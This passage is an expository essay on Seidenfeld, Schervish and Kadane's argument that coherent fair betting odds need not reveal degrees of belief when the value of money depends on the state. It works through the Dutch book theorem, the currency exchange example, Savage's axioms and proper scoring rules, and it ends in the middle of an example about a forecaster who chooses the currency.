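# Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane on when fair betting odds are not degrees of belief

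## What does the Dutch book theorem show about fair betting odds?

Decision theorists commonly infer how strongly a person believes something from the odds at which that person would bet on it. This practice rests partly on the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the following decade. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person, that together lose money however the world turns out. According to the argument, anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be offered such a set. In *When Fair Betting Odds are not Degrees of Belief*, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (1990) asked whether the argument also supplies a way of measuring belief, that is, whether a person's fair odds on an event are the same as that person's probability for it. They answered no, because odds also depend on how much the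 prize would be worth to the person if the event happened.

All three authors are at Carnegie Mellon University. Seidenfeld works where philosophy and statistics overlap, and the university's page *Teddy Seidenfeld* describes a continuing collaboration with the other two. The university lists Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane as emeritus professors of statistics. Kadane's chair is named after Leonard Savage, one of the theorists whose methods he and his co-authors judged inadequate.

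### The parts of a bet

Suppose Ann can pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. States are the ways the world might turn out, exactly one of which is true. The two states here are rain and no rain. An act is an option that yields a specified prize in each state. Buying the ticket is an act that gains Ann $0.70 if it rains and loses her $0.30 if it does not. Keeping her money is also an act, with a prize of zero in both states.

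Ann's personal probability for rain is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the probability rules. Her utility measures numerically how much a prize is worth to her. To find an act's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of the prize in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. On the standard theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

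Suppose Ann's probability for rain is 0.4 and, for sums this small, her utility is just the number of dollars. Buying the ticket for $0.30 then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.10, which is more than the zero she gets by doing nothing. At a price of $0.40, the expected utility is 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0, and she has no reason to prefer buying the ticket, selling it or doing nothing. Betting is attractive as a measure of belief because the price at which she is indifferent matches her probability, but this match depends on the assumption about her utility.

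In general, a bet on an event E at odds r:(1−r) with stake S has these payoffs:

| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | win (1−r)S | lose rS |
| Bet against E | lose (1−r)S | win rS |
| No bet | 0 | 0 |

The stake is the total that the two sides put up, and the winner takes all of it. With a stake of $1, the betting rate r is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if E happens. A person's fair odds on E are the odds at which the person is indifferent between betting on E, betting against E and not betting. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, use "betting interpretation" for the long-standing habit of identifying the betting rate at these odds with the person's degree of belief.

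### How a sure loss arises

Suppose Ben regards $0.60 as a fair price both for a $1 ticket on rain and for a $1 ticket on no rain. If a bookmaker sells him both tickets, he pays $1.20 and collects $1, because exactly one ticket wins, so he loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If he had priced each ticket at $0.40, the bookmaker would instead have bought both from him for $0.80 and collected $1, and Ben would again have lost $0.20.

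His mistake is that his two prices do not add up to 1, although the probabilities of rain and no rain must. Breaking the other probability rules leads to a similar loss. These rules require that no probability be negative, that a certain event have probability 1, and that the probability of one or other of two incompatible events equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose Ben prices a rain ticket at $0.30, a snow ticket at $0.20 and a "rain or snow" ticket at $0.40, on a day when it cannot both rain and snow. The bookmaker sells him the two separate tickets for $0.50 and buys the combined one from him for $0.40. If it rains or snows, Ben collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If it does neither, no ticket pays out. Either way, he loses the $0.10 difference between what he paid and what he received for the tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch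 Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for a breach of each rule.

If someone's odds satisfy the probability rules, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this converse of the Dutch book theorem in 1955, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The converse matters because avoiding a sure loss would be a poor reason for obeying the rules if people who obeyed them were just as exposed. It holds because, if the odds themselves are used as weights, every bet has an average payoff of zero, and so does any finite collection of bets. A collection that lost in every state would have a negative average. Odds that allow no Dutch book are called coherent, and for finite collections of bets the coherent odds are exactly those that behave like probabilities.

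The weights in that proof do not have to be anybody's beliefs. They need only be numbers that add up correctly.

### The four assumptions

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane state the theorem under four assumptions about how a person ranks bets. They suppose that, for any event, odds and stake, the person either prefers betting on the event to abstaining and abstaining to betting against it, has the reverse order of preference, or is indifferent among all three. Someone who would buy a ticket that pays if it rains for up to $0.30 and sell one for $0.50 or more, but prefers to do neither at prices in between, fits none of these profiles, yet is not obviously foolish. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, declines to define a fair rate as one that a person sets without knowing which side of the bet they will get, arguing that this definition assumes too much when the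 addition rule is at issue.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also assume that a combination of favourable bets is favourable, where a favourable bet is one the person prefers to abstaining. Likewise, a combination of fair bets is fair, and a combination of unfavourable bets is unfavourable. They assume that each event has exactly one set of fair odds. Finally, they assume dominance, which means that the person prefers one option to another if it pays more in every state.

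With these in place, the theorem shows that a person whose fair odds are not probabilities has preferences that contradict one another. Ben considers each rain ticket purchase fair, so the pair together must be fair, and he must be indifferent between buying the pair and buying nothing. But buying nothing leaves him $0.20 better off in both states, so by dominance he must strictly prefer it. His preferences contradict one another even if no bookmaker ever offers him the tickets.

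The assumptions also make fair odds independent of the size of the stake. Suppose Ann's fair rate on rain for a $1 stake is 0.4. Ten such bets have the same payoffs as one bet with a $10 stake at the same rate, and since fair bets combine into a fair bet, 0.4 is also her fair rate for $10. Her fair rate for a ten-cent stake must be 0.4 too, because ten of those bets make up a $1 bet at the same rate. A stake that isn't a rational multiple of $1 can be approximated as closely as we like by one that is. If the two stakes had different fair rates and were close enough in size, one fair bet would pay more than the other whether or not it rained, which would violate dominance.

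Real people do not bet like this. Someone who happily tosses a coin for $1 may reasonably refuse to toss it for a house, since losing their only house would do more harm than gaining a second would do good. The assumption about combinations rules such a person out. It also rules out anyone for whom the value of a bet depends on which other bets they already hold, and Armendt traces a well-known objection on this point to Henry Kyburg and Frederic Schick. He defends the fixed rate as a claim about belief rather than prudence. For example, a sailor may plan far more carefully for a storm that threatens the boat than for one that means carrying an umbrella, without being any more or less confident that a storm is coming.

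Those disputes affect how widely the theorem applies, but the 1990 criticism does not depend on them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane grant the four assumptions and ask what follows about belief.

### A rule for odds and a measure of belief

People have used the theorem in two ways. They have used it to argue that a person's betting odds ought to obey the rules of probability. They have also used it as part of a method for measuring belief, which treats odds that obey these rules as the person's degrees of belief.

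Ramsey objected that a person with incoherent beliefs would make choices that depended on the form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Armendt develops this into what he calls divided-mind inconsistency, which is giving one thing two valuations at the same time. Ben's two rain tickets together guarantee a dollar, yet he values them at $0.60 each, or $1.20 in total, and values a dollar banknote at $1. His sure loss only illustrates this discrepancy. Avoiding clever bookmakers would be a weak reason to follow the norm, since Ben could simply refuse to bet. He might even profit, because someone who bought both tickets from him at those prices would pay $1.20 and collect $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this symmetry between sure losses and sure gains to build a mock "Czech Book" argument, in which guaranteed gains are a reason to break the rules. He showed that one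 can block the argument by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones.

This seems to me the more defensible reading, but it is a reading about valuations.

Ben has given the same thing two different prices. Ann's prices are consistent, but inferring a degree of belief of 0.4 from her fair price of $0.40 requires a further premise linking prices to beliefs.

### Recovering belief from preference

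Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage each tried to supply that link, because each wanted to infer a person's unobservable beliefs from their observable choices. Ramsey began with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose one gamble gives the better of two prizes if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and a second gamble reverses the prizes. If the person is indifferent between the two gambles, they believe the proposition to degree one half. Ramsey used gambles on that proposition to build a scale for the value of other prizes. He could then work out degrees of belief in other propositions from the gambles a person would exchange for a sure prize. He mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, after setting out his axioms for preference. In 1954, Savage derived a probability and a utility together from axioms about preferences among acts.

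De Finetti relied on betting more directly. He thought that a notion of practical significance needed an operational definition, as in the physics of Mach and Einstein, and that without one, talk of probability was "verbal diarrhoea". Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti used bets to measure degrees of belief, though many readers have taken him to define a degree of belief as a disposition to bet. De Finetti described a person's opinions as "not directly observable" and proposed to test them through decisions, which suggests that the opinions exist before anyone offers a bet. He also worried that the value of money does not rise in proportion to its amount, and that a bettor facing an opponent might have reasons to hide an opinion. Berkovitz notes, following Eriksson and Hájek, that these worries make no sense if the bet defines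 the belief.

The question in the 1990 paper arises only if betting odds measure degrees of belief rather than define them. If Ann's degree of belief in rain is by definition her fair price for a rain ticket, the price cannot misstate it. A price that measures her belief can be wrong, and de Finetti already knew of some ways this could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, in which a person who must post odds on a mathematical claim may know that logic settles it but not which way. Any rate strictly between 0 and 1 then allows a sure loss, so the person may do better to post 0 or 1, even though the evidence warrants only moderate confidence.

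One can also keep the norm and give up the definition. David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, points out that the norm is only interesting if people can break it, for instance by believing P strongly without believing "P or Q" as strongly. But if someone can hold a belief without the other beliefs that should accompany it, Christensen sees no reason why they could not also hold it without the preferences that should accompany it. A being with beliefs but no preferences would still be making a mistake if it thought P more likely than "P or Q", and the mistake could hardly lie in its preferences.

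Christensen therefore replaces the definition with a looser connection. A degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2:1, in which the believer puts up $200 against $100. Other things being equal, the believer should judge this bet fair, but may still refuse it because of risk aversion or the declining marginal value of money. Christensen concludes that if a set of beliefs sanctions odds that guarantee a loss, the beliefs are defective. He admits that this argument gives up certainty for plausibility, and he still allows that preferences are often a reliable guide to belief. His account also allows for the case that concerned Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in which a dollar matters more to a person in one state than in another, so other things are not equal.

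Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept that the Dutch book argument gives prudential grounds for coherent betting and tests whether someone's betting is coherent. They deny only that passing this test makes fair odds degrees of belief. The four assumptions require Ann to rank bets consistently, but none of them requires a dollar to be worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If a dollar is worth the same to her on both, her price of $0.40 for the rain ticket matches a probability of 0.4. If it is worth more to her in the rain, the same price corresponds to a lower probability, and her odds are still coherent.

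## How can one coherent person have two different sets of fair odds?

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane illustrate the problem with a man named Smith, who is indifferent among three tickets. Each pays $1 in a different one of three states, s1, s2 and s3. If a dollar is worth the same to him in every state, he must think the states equally likely and give each a probability of 1/3.

Smith is also indifferent among a ticket that pays 100 yen if s1 occurs, one that pays 125 yen if s2 occurs and one that pays 150 yen if s3 occurs. If a yen is worth the same to him in every state, the larger prizes must make up for lower probabilities, so his probabilities q1, q2 and q3 satisfy 100q1 = 125q2 = 150q3. Because they add up to 1, they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

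| State | Dollar ticket | Probability inferred | Yen ticket | Probability inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | $1 | 1/3 | 100 yen | 15/37 (about 0.41) |
| s2 | $1 | 1/3 | 125 yen | 12/37 (about 0.32) |
| s3 | $1 | 1/3 | 150 yen | 10/37 (about 0.27) |

Both sets of odds are coherent, and Smith's bets in each currency meet the four assumptions behind the Dutch book theorem. But s1 and s3 are equally likely on the dollar odds, while on the yen odds s1 is one and a half times as likely as s3.

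Smith's two sets of odds are consistent because the states are exchange rates. A dollar trades for 100 yen in s1, 125 yen in s2 and 150 yen in s3. If he wins $1 in s3, he can change it for 150 yen, so the dollar ticket and the yen ticket on s3 are worth the same to him. The same holds for the tickets on s1 and s2. Anyone indifferent among the three dollar tickets must therefore be indifferent among the three yen tickets.

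### One set of preferences, two descriptions

The two inferences differ in their numeraire, the currency treated as worth the same in every state. Each numeraire gives a probability and a utility that together reproduce Smith's preferences when acts are ranked by expected utility.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dollar as numeraire:** probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility of $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
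| Utility of 1 yen | 1/100 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| **Yen as numeraire:** probability | 15/37 | 12/37 | 10/37 |
| Utility of $1 | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Utility of 1 yen | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first pair, utility is state-independent for dollars (a dollar has the same value whichever state occurs) and state-dependent for yen. In the second pair, it is the other way round.

Both pairs even give the same number of yen that Smith would accept for a dollar before he knows the exchange rate. With the dollar as numeraire, one yen has an expected utility of (1/100 + 1/125 + 1/150)/3 = 37/4500, so a dollar is worth 4500/37, or about 121.62, yen. With the yen as numeraire, a dollar is worth 100 × 15/37 + 125 × 12/37 + 150 × 10/37 yen, which is again 4500/37. We therefore could not tell which pair is right by asking Smith to trade currencies in advance.

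A bookmaker can't exploit the two sets of odds either. Suppose Smith buys the 150-yen ticket on s3 at his fair price in yen, 40.54, and sells the $1 ticket on s3 at his fair price in dollars, about $0.33. The tickets cancel out, so he has exchanged 40.54 yen for a third of a dollar, at a rate of 121.62 yen to the dollar. He loses about 7 cents in s1, but gains about 1 cent in s2 and 6 cents in s3.

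*State-Dependent Utilities*, a 1990 companion paper by the same three authors in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, shows how this can mislead a questioner. Suppose an agent really gives each exchange rate a probability of 1/3 and values dollars equally in all three states. A questioner who assumes that yen have constant value asks for the agent's fair price for the 150-yen ticket. The ticket is worth a dollar with probability 1/3, and each yen of the price costs the agent 37/4500 of a dollar on average. The fair price is therefore (1/3) ÷ (37/4500), or 40.54 yen. The questioner divides 40.54 by 150 and infers a probability of 0.27.

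The agent answered honestly and made no mistake. The inferred figure is too low because the ticket pays only when yen are at their cheapest, while the agent pays the price in every state. The questioner cannot notice the error, because the same procedure gives 0.41 and 0.32 for the other two states and the three figures add up to 1.

Using small stakes does not help here. It largely deals with de Finetti's worry that the value of money does not rise in proportion to its amount, but this agent's utility is already linear in money, since 20 yen are worth twice as much as 10 yen in every state. The problem is that the value of each yen differs between states, and by the same proportion whether the stake is one yen or a million.

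### Any probability can fit

Exchange rates make the example easy to follow, but the result is general. Let P(s) be a person's probability for state s, and let U(x, s) be the utility of prize x in that state. An act f that yields the prize f(s) in each state has an expected utility of

Σ P(s) U(f(s), s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Now choose any other probability P* that gives zero to exactly the same states as P does. For each remaining state, define a new utility

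U*(x, s) = U(x, s) × P(s)/P*(s).

When we multiply U*(x, s) by P*(s), the P*(s) cancels and leaves P(s)U(x, s), the state's original contribution to expected utility. States with probability zero contribute nothing either way. Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before, so P* and U* together reproduce all of the person's preferences.

In Smith's case, moving from the dollar odds to the yen odds multiplies the utility of a dollar by 37/45 in s1, 37/36 in s2 and 37/30 in s3. These factors are in the same ratio as the exchange rates, 100:125:150. We could also invent a currency to produce almost any odds. For example, Smith might have a token that he can redeem for $2.40 in s1 and $0.30 in each of the other two states. With uniform probabilities, the token is worth $1 to him on average. A ticket that pays one token only in s1 is worth $0.80, so his fair price for it is 0.8 tokens.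 A questioner who assumed that tokens had constant value would conclude that Smith was 80% confident of s1.

Others had stated versions of this result before 1990, including Kenneth Arrow, Herman Rubin, and, jointly, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. Arrow met the problem in the theory of insurance, where the event people insure against may well change how much money is worth to them. In 1974 he avoided it by assuming that the states had objective probabilities, so he did not have to infer anyone's beliefs from their choices.

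Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short modern proof and points out that one can always choose P* to make all the states equally likely, whatever probabilities the person's choices first suggested. He also applies the result to Ramsey's method. Suppose we look for a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake by checking that the person is always willing to swap the prize for its being true with the prize for its being false. Someone who believes it to degree 1/2 and values money equally either way will pass this test, but so will someone who believes it to degree 1/3 and values money twice as much if it is true. Stipulating that the proposition makes no difference to the value of money would assume what the method was supposed to establish.

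The condition about zero-probability states is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a political expert who expects a candidate to win and regards that outcome as such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She will pay nothing for a ticket on the candidate. Someone certain that the candidate would lose would also pay nothing, so the expert's bets do not even show whether she thinks the candidate could win.

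### Rigid rods

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane compare choosing a numeraire to choosing a rigid measuring rod in Henri Poincaré's philosophy of geometry. Surveyors who lay rods end to end to find the geometry of a space must assume that a rod keeps its length when they move it. Poincaré imagined a world in which moving away from the centre shrinks everything in the same proportion, including the rods and the people carrying them. The inhabitants would take their rods to be rigid and conclude that their space was not Euclidean. An outsider could explain the same measurements by saying that the space is Euclidean and the rods shrink.

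In the comparison, states correspond to places, the numeraire to the rod and probabilities to the geometry. Smith's questioner will conclude that the three states are equally likely if the dollar is treated as rigid, but not if the yen is. Checking a currency is harder than checking a rod in one respect, because only one state occurs, so nobody can directly compare a dollar in s1 with a dollar in s3.

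A questioner could offer Smith prizes in both currencies at once, much like laying two rods side by side. Smith prefers 125 yen to a dollar if the state is s1, and prefers the dollar if it is s3, so the two currencies cannot both have constant value. A questioner who had used only yen would learn from this that the assumption of constant value needed checking.

But those choices reveal only the ratio between the two values in each state. The dollar may be steady while the yen loses value from s1 to s3, the yen may be steady while the dollar gains, or both may change. If the dollar gains in the same proportion as the yen loses, Smith's probabilities are about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which match neither set of odds.

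### Settling the matter by convention

Agreeing always to use the pair of probability and utility in which utility is state-independent would not settle which probabilities are Smith's, because each currency supplies such a pair. A decision theorist could adopt this rule as a convention, which is how Poincaré came to see the choice of a geometry. But if a bank in New York and a bank in Tokyo both consulted Smith about the exchange rate and each applied the rule in its own currency, the first would report a 33% chance of 150 yen to the dollar and the second a 27% chance. If they offered him prizes in both currencies together, no pair would satisfy the rule, because his preference between 125 yen and a dollar depends on the state.

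Baccelli accepts that all the pairs predict the same behaviour, except in some strategic settings, but thinks the choice between them still matters when the aim is to find out what someone believes. We often want an expert's opinion to help us make our own decision, and a convention that predicts the expert's bets may still give us the wrong probability to act on.

He also rejects an appeal to simplicity. When a theory depends on an assumption, theorists sometimes keep it even though it fits the evidence imperfectly, but here the rival pairs fit the evidence equally well. Moreover, economists who study insurance do without state-independent utility.

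Theorists need some standard way to write down preferences, and the convention gives them one. But it cannot be evidence that a dollar, rather than a yen, has the same value to Smith in every state.

### Betting on a wife's survival

A third reply is that the examples misdescribe the prizes, because $1 when the dollar is strong and $1 when it is weak should count as different prizes if they differ in value. Savage gave this answer to the economist Robert Aumann, who had written to him about a man betting on whether his wife would survive a serious illness. Jacques Drèze published Aumann's letter in 1987, as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, in an appendix to a chapter of his own.

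Baccelli develops the case by making the husband a surgeon who knows the operation well. His wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation, so she asks a decision theorist to infer that opinion from his bets. In one version, the husband's probability that she would survive is 1/2, but if she died he would enjoy everything less, and money would be worth half as much to him.

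His fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if she survives is two-thirds of a dollar. The ticket has an expected utility of 1/2. Paying p dollars loses him p in utility if she survives and p/2 if she dies, an average of 3p/4, which equals 1/2 when p = 2/3. His wife would hear that he put her chances at two in three, though he thinks they are even, and she might agree to the operation because of it. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would pay up to the full dollar for the ticket, and she would hear that he was certain she would live.

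The case is fairly realistic. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses a similar one, about how likely a wife thinks her husband is to recover. It lists insurance, legal judgments, property and medical decisions among the areas where researchers commonly try to measure beliefs even though the value of a prize may depend on the event.

Savage redescribes the husband's possible prizes as combinations such as "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died", rather than sums such as $50. Each combination can have a single fixed value, however much he values one over another. This is a natural way to describe what he cares about, but it creates a difficulty when combined with Savage's method, which requires preferences over every possible assignment of prizes to states.

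With just those two prizes and the two states in which she lives or dies, there are four acts, one for each way of assigning a prize to each state. Only one is possible, the act that yields "$50 and she has survived" if she lives and "$50 and she has died" if she dies. One of the others yields "$50 and she has survived" whether she lives or dies. If we redescribed Smith's prizes in the same way, only one act in 27 would be possible, however many sums of money we included.

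Savage's method needs such acts because it ranks prizes by supposing that the person receives the same prize in every state. No bookmaker could offer the husband that choice, and it is unclear what his answer would mean if he were asked to imagine it. *A Note on States and Acts* examines three ways to handle acts that assign a prize to a state inconsistent with it, and finds that each limits what we can learn about beliefs from choice experiments.

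Baccelli also objects that redescribing prizes removes state-dependent utility by definition. Savage presented state-independence as a condition that a person's preferences might or might not meet. If every prize includes the state in which it occurs, no preferences could violate it, even those of someone who values money less when ill.

If we kept the new prizes but discarded the impossible acts, each prize would occur in only one state, and we could rescale its value to fit a different probability, as in the general proof. The husband's fair price of two-thirds of a dollar fits a probability of 1/2 if money would be worth half as much to him after his wife's death, and a probability of 0.9 if money would then be worth four and a half times as much.

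## Do Savage's axioms or scoring rules avoid the problem?

The husband's bets fit more than one probability, but Savage proved in 1954 that preferences obeying his axioms determine exactly one. Robert Aumann and Frank Anscombe proved a similar theorem in 1963. Both proofs are correct, and both assume that a person ranks prizes the same way in every state. The husband meets that assumption as long as the prizes are sums of money.

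### Same ranking, different values

Savage's axioms require that someone who prefers one prize to another also prefers it in every state they consider possible. The husband prefers $50 to $20 whether his wife survives or dies. The axioms also require that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. He would rather bet on her survival than on her death, whether the prize is $20 or $50. Money is worth half as much to him if she dies, but halving the value of every sum leaves their order unchanged.

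Anscombe and Aumann allow the prize in each state to be a lottery with stated chances. For example, if the Republicans win the next presidential election, an act might give an even chance of $10 or $20. If they lose, it might give a one-in-four chance of $5 and a three-in-four chance of $10. The theory makes the stronger assumption that a person ranks such lotteries the same way in every state, which rules out anyone who is more cautious with money in one state than in another.

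It does not rule out the husband. If a person ranks all lotteries in the same way in every state, the utility of prize x in state s has the form

U(x, s) = a(s)u(x) + b(s),

where u is the same in every state and a(s) is positive. The b(s) terms add the same amount to every act's expected utility, so they have no effect on choices. The number a(s) measures how much the differences between prizes matter in that state. Since the formula for expected utility multiplies a(s) by P(s), the person's choices reveal only the product of the two.

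For the husband, P is 1/2 in both states, while a is 1 if his wife survives and 1/2 if she dies. The products are 1/2 and 1/4, or 2/3 and 1/3 when rescaled to add up to 1. A theorist who applies the theorem sets a(s) to the same value in both states and concludes that the husband's probability of her survival is 2/3, the same wrong answer that his bets gave.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) explain in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* that the Anscombe–Aumann axioms guarantee exactly one probability-utility pair with state-independent utility, but that infinitely many pairs with state-dependent utility fit the same preferences. Before we can call the probability in the state-independent pair the person's own, we must assume that each prize has the same value in every state. They call this assumption "ineffable" in Savage's language because no preference between acts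 could express it. Smith satisfies the axioms whether the prizes are all in dollars or all in yen, but each currency gives him a different "unique" probability.

### Small worlds

Savage found a version of the problem. Nobody can list everything that might affect a decision's outcome, so people reason about a "small world" that leaves out most of the detail. A new car might count as a prize in such a world, although its worth depends on fuel prices, the owner's health and much else. Savage showed that someone's preferences in a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still yield a different probability for an event than their preferences in the larger world.

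In their 1990 companion paper, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane attribute this puzzle to state-dependent utility. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the person's probability is uniform, so x is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it. One unit of some prize is worth 2x in state x, so its value rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, and averages 1.

A ticket that pays one unit if x is below 1/2 has an expected utility equal to the area under the line 2x from 0 to 1/2, which is 1/4. A quarter of a unit for certain also has an expected utility of 1/4, so the person is indifferent between the two. Anyone who assumes the unit has constant value will infer that the person gives the event a probability of 1/4, when the person actually gives it 1/2. The person violates none of the axioms, because more of the prize is better in every state.

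The smallness of the world therefore does not cause the trouble. Adding detail helps only if the prizes in the more detailed description have constant value, and the axioms provide no way to check that they do. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way, but admitted he could not find a workable test.

### Sets of probabilities

Some people have no exact probabilities, which may be why they would neither buy nor sell a rain ticket at prices between $0.30 and $0.50. The 1995 paper gives axioms for such people's preferences and represents those preferences by a set of probability-utility pairs. A person prefers one act to another when the first has a higher expected utility under every pair in the set.

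State-dependent utility is harder to exclude here than in the standard theory. Seidenfeld and colleagues begin with two probability–utility pairs that differ in the probability of a state (0.1 or 0.3) and in the value of a middling prize (0.1 or 0.4, where the worst prize has value 0 and the best has value 1). No other pair with state-independent utility fits all the preferences that these two share. They then suppose that the person strictly prefers the middling prize to a 10% chance of the best one, and strictly prefers a 40% chance of the best one to the middling prize. Adding these preferences excludes both pairs, but the person's preferences still satisfy a version of the Anscombe–Aumann condition. A further axiom guarantees that there are "almost" state-independent utilities, which differ between states by as little as we like, except in states whose total probability is as small as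 we like. Seidenfeld and colleagues do not claim that even the state-independent pairs identify anyone's beliefs.

### Forecasts and outside stakes

De Finetti came to prefer scoring rules to bets because a bettor faces an opponent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, illustrate his worry with an example similar to this one. Suppose Ann now gives rain a probability of 0.6, and must name a price at which an opponent may buy from her, or sell to her, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If she is certain that the opponent values the ticket at $0.80 or more, she can name $0.70 and expect to sell the ticket for ten cents more than it is worth to her.

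A scoring rule removes the opponent. The forecaster reports a number q for an event and pays a penalty that depends on q and on whether the event happens. Under the Brier score, the penalty is (1−q)² if it happens and q² if it does not. If the forecaster's probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p),

which is smallest when q = p. A penalty under which people do best by reporting their own probability is a proper scoring rule.

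This calculation assumes that a unit of penalty is equally bad for the forecaster whether or not the event happens. De Finetti argued that one could ignore the declining marginal value of money if the payoffs were small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, showed that the forecaster's fortune, apart from those payoffs, must also be independent of the event.

Suppose a farmer will have $30,000 if there is a drought and $90,000 if there is not. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, losing a dollar hurts the farmer three times as much in a drought. If the farmer's probability for a drought is 1/4, the drought penalty has weight 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 and the other penalty has weight 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Because the weights are equal, the farmer does best to report 1/2 instead of 1/4. Dividing all the penalties by a thousand would not change this.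 The farmer's tastes are not unusual, since a given level of wealth is worth the same to the farmer with or without a drought.

Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988) compares scoring rules with two other methods for eliciting an expert's probability. In the lottery method, the expert chooses between a prize that is won if the event happens and the same prize won with a stated chance, and the questioner adjusts the chance until the expert is indifferent. In the promissory note method, the expert prices a note that pays a fixed sum if the event happens.

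| Expert's utility for money | Other stakes in the event | Lottery method | Scoring rule or promissory note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None or some | Gives the expert's probability | Gives the expert's probability |
| Nonlinear | None | Gives the expert's probability | Approaches it as the payoffs shrink to zero |
| Nonlinear | Some | Can give another number | Can give another number |

The lottery method works even when utility is nonlinear, because both options have the same two outcomes, winning the prize or not. But under the Brier scoring rule, a very cautious expert can report 1/2 to fix the penalty at 1/4 whatever happens.

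Kadane and Winkler obtained especially extreme results for an expert in a market at equilibrium. To see how this could happen, suppose the farmer can buy as many $1 drought tickets as they like at $0.35 each. They will keep buying until one more is worth exactly $0.35 to them. A questioner who then asks for the farmer's fair price will learn the market price and nothing about the farmer's opinion.

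Even the first row of the table depends on a dollar having the same value in every state. The husband's utility is linear in money, but the lottery method would still give 2/3 for his wife's survival, the same figure his bets gave.

### The same losses in two currencies

Schervish and colleagues extend the 1990 argument from bets to any decision in which a person pays a loss. They first prove that each numeraire fixes exactly one probability-utility pair. Start with any pair that fits the person's preferences, and let v(s) be the value it gives to one unit of the numeraire in state s. If c is the average of these values, weighted by P, define

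Q(s) = P(s)v(s)/c.

These numbers add up to 1. If we rescale the utilities in each state by P(s)/Q(s), as in the general result about rival pairs, the numeraire is worth c in every state. No other probability would make the numeraire's value constant, because any such probability must be proportional to P(s)v(s).

This matters for decisions. Suppose someone must choose between d1 and d2, whose costs depend on the state. A crown is worth half a franc in state 1 and two francs in state 2.

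| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of d1 in francs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost of d2 in francs | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of d1 in crowns | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of d2 in crowns | 2 | 0.5 |

The rows in crowns describe the same losses as the rows in francs, but a minimax decision-maker will choose differently in the two currencies. Such a person uses no probabilities and picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In francs, the worst-case loss is 2 for d1 and 1 for d2, so they pick d2. In crowns, it is 1 for d1 and 2 for d2, so they pick d1.

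A Bayesian, who minimises expected loss, makes the same reversal if they give each state a probability of 1/2 in both currencies. In francs, the expected cost is 1.25 for d1 and 1 for d2, so they choose d2. In crowns, it is 1 for d1 and 1.25 for d2, so they choose d1.

The Bayesian can avoid this by changing the probabilities along with the currency. Suppose the Bayesian uses the even probabilities for costs in francs. Multiplying them by the value of a crown in each state gives 0.25 and 1, which we rescale to 0.2 and 0.8. With these probabilities, d1 has an expected cost of 1 crown and d2 of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 crowns. The Bayesian chooses d2, as in francs.

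But if the probabilities are even for crowns, they are 0.8 and 0.2 for francs, and d1 is the better choice in both currencies. A consistent Bayesian who judges the states "fifty-fifty" therefore also needs to know which currency that judgment goes with.

### A forecaster who chooses the currency

A forecaster facing a Brier penalty makes the same kind of decision, with the possible reports as options. If the penalty is in crowns, the forecaster minimises its expected value under the probability associated with crowns, and does so by reporting that probability. The scoring rule is still proper, but the probability it elicits depends on the currency. Smith's reports, like his odds, would differ depending on whether the penalty was in dollars or yen.

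Schervish and colleagues show that a forecaster can also gain by choosing the currency. Suppose the states are those of the small-worlds example, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1 when francs are the numeraire. A crown is worth 2x francs, which averages one franc. The forecaster gives a probability that x is below 1/2.

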